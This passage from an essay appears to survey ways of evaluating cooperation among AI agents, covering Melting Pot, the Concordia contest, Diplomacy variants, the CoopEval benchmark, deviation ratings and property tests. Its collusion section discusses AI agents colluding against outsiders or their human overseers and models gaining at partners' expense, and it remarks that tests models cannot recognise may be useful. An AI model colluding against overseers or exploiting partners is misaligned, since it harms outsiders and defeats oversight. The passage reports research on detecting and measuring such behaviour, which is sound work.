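Six models can fill seven seats in 6⁷ = 279,936 ways. Ignoring which model plays which country reduces this to the 792 line-ups mentioned earlier, but it discards useful information because the countries' positions differ. Playing five games with each of the 792 line-ups, at three million tokens per game, would still take about 12 billion tokens.

A fixed set of partners keeps the number of games manageable. If each of the six models takes each seat in turn among the same partners, there are only 42 arrangements. At five games each, that makes 210 games, compared with 30 for self-play.

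*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) used this approach for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It included more than 80 test scenarios made from 21 small game worlds, including one in which berries grow only if somebody cleans a river. In scenarios with partners, the agents play in a familiar world with unfamiliar bots. The tested agents are the majority in resident scenarios and the minority in visitor scenarios, where they may have to adapt to the bots' conventions. In universalization scenarios, there are no bots and every player is a copy of the same agent, so self-play was one test among several.

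The main Melting Pot score is the average payoff of the tested agents alone. Leibo and colleagues also suggest reporting the bots' average payoff and how equal the bots' payoffs are, which may indicate how the agents would affect people. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), each scenario also specifies the players' roles, which would matter in Diplomacy because the seats aren't equivalent.

The 2021 results show why both sides' payoffs matter. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents for their own reward and others for the group's average reward. In versions of the stag hunt and battle of the sexes, two kinds of group-rewarded agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts when playing with their training partners. With unfamiliar bots, these group-rewarded agents scored closer to random because they had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

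Across the test worlds, the bots usually earned more alongside group-rewarded agents than alongside selfish ones. In the river-cleaning game, only group-rewarded agents did significantly better than random.

Smith and colleagues used test populations with language models in the 2024 Concordia contest. Twenty-five teams submitted agents built around the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so differences in score came from the teams' code. The scenarios involved merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance, friends choosing a pub, and contestants on a reality show. Teams practiced on public scenarios, but the organizers ranked their agents on hidden ones and then had the leading agents play one another.

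On a scale from the worst possible score to the best, the average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Several teams reported much higher scores in practice than they got in the final evaluation, so they may have fitted their agents to the public scenarios. A published test population can therefore stop being a good test of how an agent treats strangers.

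The cheapest design changes one player and keeps everything else fixed. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each tested model played France in 20 games of ordinary Diplomacy, with messages. Copies of Devstral-Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, always played the other six powers. Testing a model cost between $15 and $250.

Their score adds the last year France survived to the number of supply centers it held then, with a bonus for winning early. It measures only France's own success, which is reasonable in a game with a single winner but may penalize a model for keeping its alliances. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even as its army grew, and it beat another model, Kimi-K2, by 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In games without messages, its lead was 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest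 that good relationships may have made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory.

The same design would suit Welfare Diplomacy if researchers also reported the other six powers' points. They would need to rotate the tested model through all seven seats, because a model that does well as France might struggle as Austria, which has more neighbors. They would also need more than one kind of partner. A ranking based only on games with Devstral-Small could reward models for exploiting its weaknesses.

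### CoopEval: every match-up in small games

Tewolde and colleagues avoided choosing a test population by using games small enough to play every match-up. Their benchmark, CoopEval, has four social dilemmas.

| Game | Result of full cooperation | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points each | Defecting against a cooperator earns 3 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Both name a price of $5 and earn 5 each | Naming $4 when the other names $5 earns 6 |
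| Trust game | One player invests, the other shares the return, and each earns 10 | Keeping the whole return earns 20 |
| Public goods game (three players) | All contribute and earn 1.5 each | Keeping one's contribution while the others give earns 2 |

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximize its own points. They formed 36 ordered pairs and 216 ordered trios, and each match-up ran three times. The study produced more than 50,000 decisions.

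Tewolde and colleagues ran each game on its own and then with four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners each round and see those partners' recent records. A longer version also shows the records of the partners' past partners.
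- **Mediation.** Players propose mediators and vote on them, then decide whether to let the winning mediator choose their moves.
- **Contracts.** Players propose and vote on payments that depend on what each player does.

They proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism. For reputation, the proof applies to the longer records, and for the shorter ones it uses a weaker kind of equilibrium. In practice, the mechanisms had very different effects. On the table's scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

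| Mechanism | Average over all match-ups | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, short records | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, long records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The drop from 0.587 to 0.321 or lower is especially relevant to self-play. Most of the cooperation that repetition had sustained disappeared when partners changed every round, even though players could see how their new partners had behaved. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than with one that had no record. In Welfare Diplomacy, the same seven players meet every turn for ten years, so a high score there may depend on having stable partners.

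These results don't prove that reputation is a weak mechanism. Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that CoopEval compared particular implementations, and that its reputation games gave players no way to agree on how to interpret one another's records.

The last column of the table comes from replicator dynamics, a simple simulation of evolution. Every model starts with an equal share of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, models with above-average payoffs gain share and the others lose it. Without a mechanism, the process removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that did badly out of cooperation, and nearly all the remaining models cooperated.

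CoopEval also ranks models by deviation ratings, a method that Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed in *Deviation Ratings* because average scores depend on how many copies of each agent are in the pool. The two stubborn agents that each insisted on a different agreement are an example. Averaged over both seats, each earns 2.5 with its copy and 0 with the other agent, so each averages 1.25 across the two partners. Adding a duplicate of one agent to the pool raises that agent's average to 1.67 and lowers the other's to 0.83, but leaves their deviation ratings unchanged.

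The method starts from an equilibrium, a pattern of choices from which no player can gain by switching to one fixed choice. A model's rating is

expected payoff from switching to that model − expected payoff from following the pattern

No switch increases payoff, so every rating is 0 or below, and higher ratings are better. If several equilibria exist, the method uses those in which switching reduces payoff the most. Here are all three measures for the games with contracts.

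| Model | Average payoff | Payoff after selection | Average rank by deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.138 | 0.999 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.055 | 0.979 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.778 | 0.714 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.557 | 0.798 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.372 | 4.8 |

Qwen has a higher average payoff than Claude, though both averages have wide margins of error. Claude does better on the other two measures. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts, which mattered less once selection had reduced the number of defectors.

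Both versions of Gemini averaged more than 1, which is more than a player gets from full cooperation. In these four games, no outcome has a higher total than full cooperation, and contracts only move points between players, so a model can average above 1 only if its partners average below 1. If we judged cooperation by a model's own payoff, such a model would look like the best cooperator in the table, even though part of its payoff came at its partners' expense.

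### Testing the properties behind the outcome

Payoffs show what happened but often not why. To address this, Tilli proposes in the Cooperative AI Foundation essay discussed earlier that researchers measure how much of a given property an agent has and separately study how that property affects what happens between agents.

Tilli's list has five groups: what motivates an agent, how well it understands itself and others, how it communicates and keeps commitments, how it responds to social norms, and how well it reasons strategically. Several items correspond to ways that copies of GPT-4 failed in the exploitation games. A single welfare score combines these failures, but separate tests could check whether a model notices that an ally has become untrustworthy, whether it helps punish an aggressor, and whether it protects itself.

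Researchers can test one property with many small tasks, which makes the property easier to separate from general reasoning ability and the effects of wording. Some of these tasks may also be harder for a model to recognize as tests. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* extends the proposal to properties that appear only in relation to other agents, so some of the testing still requires partner agents.

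However, a useful ability doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms including price, color and delivery date. In some games, one or both sides received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. The informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, so they would have passed a test of understanding others.

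Only playing out the negotiation revealed that they often failed to use that knowledge. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's payoff rose and the seller's fell. When both sides had one, their combined payoff was 1.148, up from 1.096 when neither did, but the seller's payoff still fell.

Tilli accepts that scenarios remain useful for checking predictions. If a property is missing from the list or badly defined, the predictions will fail when agents with known properties play. Scenario scores can also help identify properties. *Beyond the high score* (2025) infers cooperative abilities from the results of a Melting Pot contest, and Smith and colleagues did the same for Concordia. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best Concordia agents apart from the baseline, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. These ability profiles depend on the organizers'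 judgment of which abilities each scenario required.

### Cooperation or collusion?

Even a full list of the players' payoffs leaves out the effects on people who aren't playing. Suppose two sellers earn 3 each when they compete and 5 each when they agree to raise prices, while their customers' utility falls from 8 to 2. The sellers' root Nash welfare rises from 3 to 5. If the customers count as a third party, root Nash welfare falls from 4.16 to 3.68.

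*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination and conflict usually lower the players' Nash welfare, but successful collusion against outsiders raises it. An agent that cooperates very well with its copies could therefore be more dangerous if their shared goal harms someone else.

Mukobi and colleagues concede that they can't measurably distinguish cooperation from collusion, and leave this to future work. They also say it is unclear how to make AI agents better at cooperating without helping them collude against their human overseers. Welfare Diplomacy can show six powers ganging up on the seventh, because the victim has a score, but the game has no outsiders, so it can't show harm to them.

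Researchers disagree about how to define collusion. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) defines it by the players' actual payoffs, regardless of what they intended. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) also counts harm to outside parties, and has the platform operator, not the agents, judge what is harmful. This broader definition fits the price-fixing example better, since the customers are not players in the game. But someone has to decide which outsiders count and how to measure their losses.

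One possible test would have the same agents play two versions of a game. A joint plan benefits the players in both versions but harms an outsider in only one. Agents that carry out the plan both times would have equally high Nash welfare, so the collusion would show up only in the outsider's losses. Tewolde similarly argues that evaluations should measure who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it.

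### What to report

Few evaluations can include every measure. Placing each agent among the same fixed partners and publishing every player's score probably gives the most information for the effort, because the agent's payoff, its partners' payoffs and the effect of replacing it with another tested agent can all be calculated from the same games.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it misses |
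|---|---|---|
| Root Nash welfare in self-play, with each player's utility and the score for random play | How well does a group of copies do? | Behavior toward defectors and unfamiliar agents |
| Agent's own payoff among fixed partners | How well does the agent do with others? | Whether its partners paid for its success |
| Partners' payoffs | How well do others do alongside the agent? | Whether the agent let them exploit it |
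| Change when another agent takes the seat | What difference does this agent make? | Its effect with other partners or a different replacement |
| Exploitability, with the victims' losses | Does attacking the agent pay, and what does it cost the victims? | Attackers better than the one used |
| Average payoff over all match-ups | How well does the agent do in this pool? | How much the result depends on who is in the pool |
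| Payoff after selection | Does the agent still do well as successful agents spread? | Agents that were not in the original pool |
| Deviation rating | How does the agent rank when duplicates don't count? | How well the group does |
| Tests of separate properties | Why might the agent cooperate or fail to? | Whether it uses those abilities in a real interaction |
| Outsiders' payoffs | Did the players gain at someone else's expense? | Harm to anyone the researchers left out |
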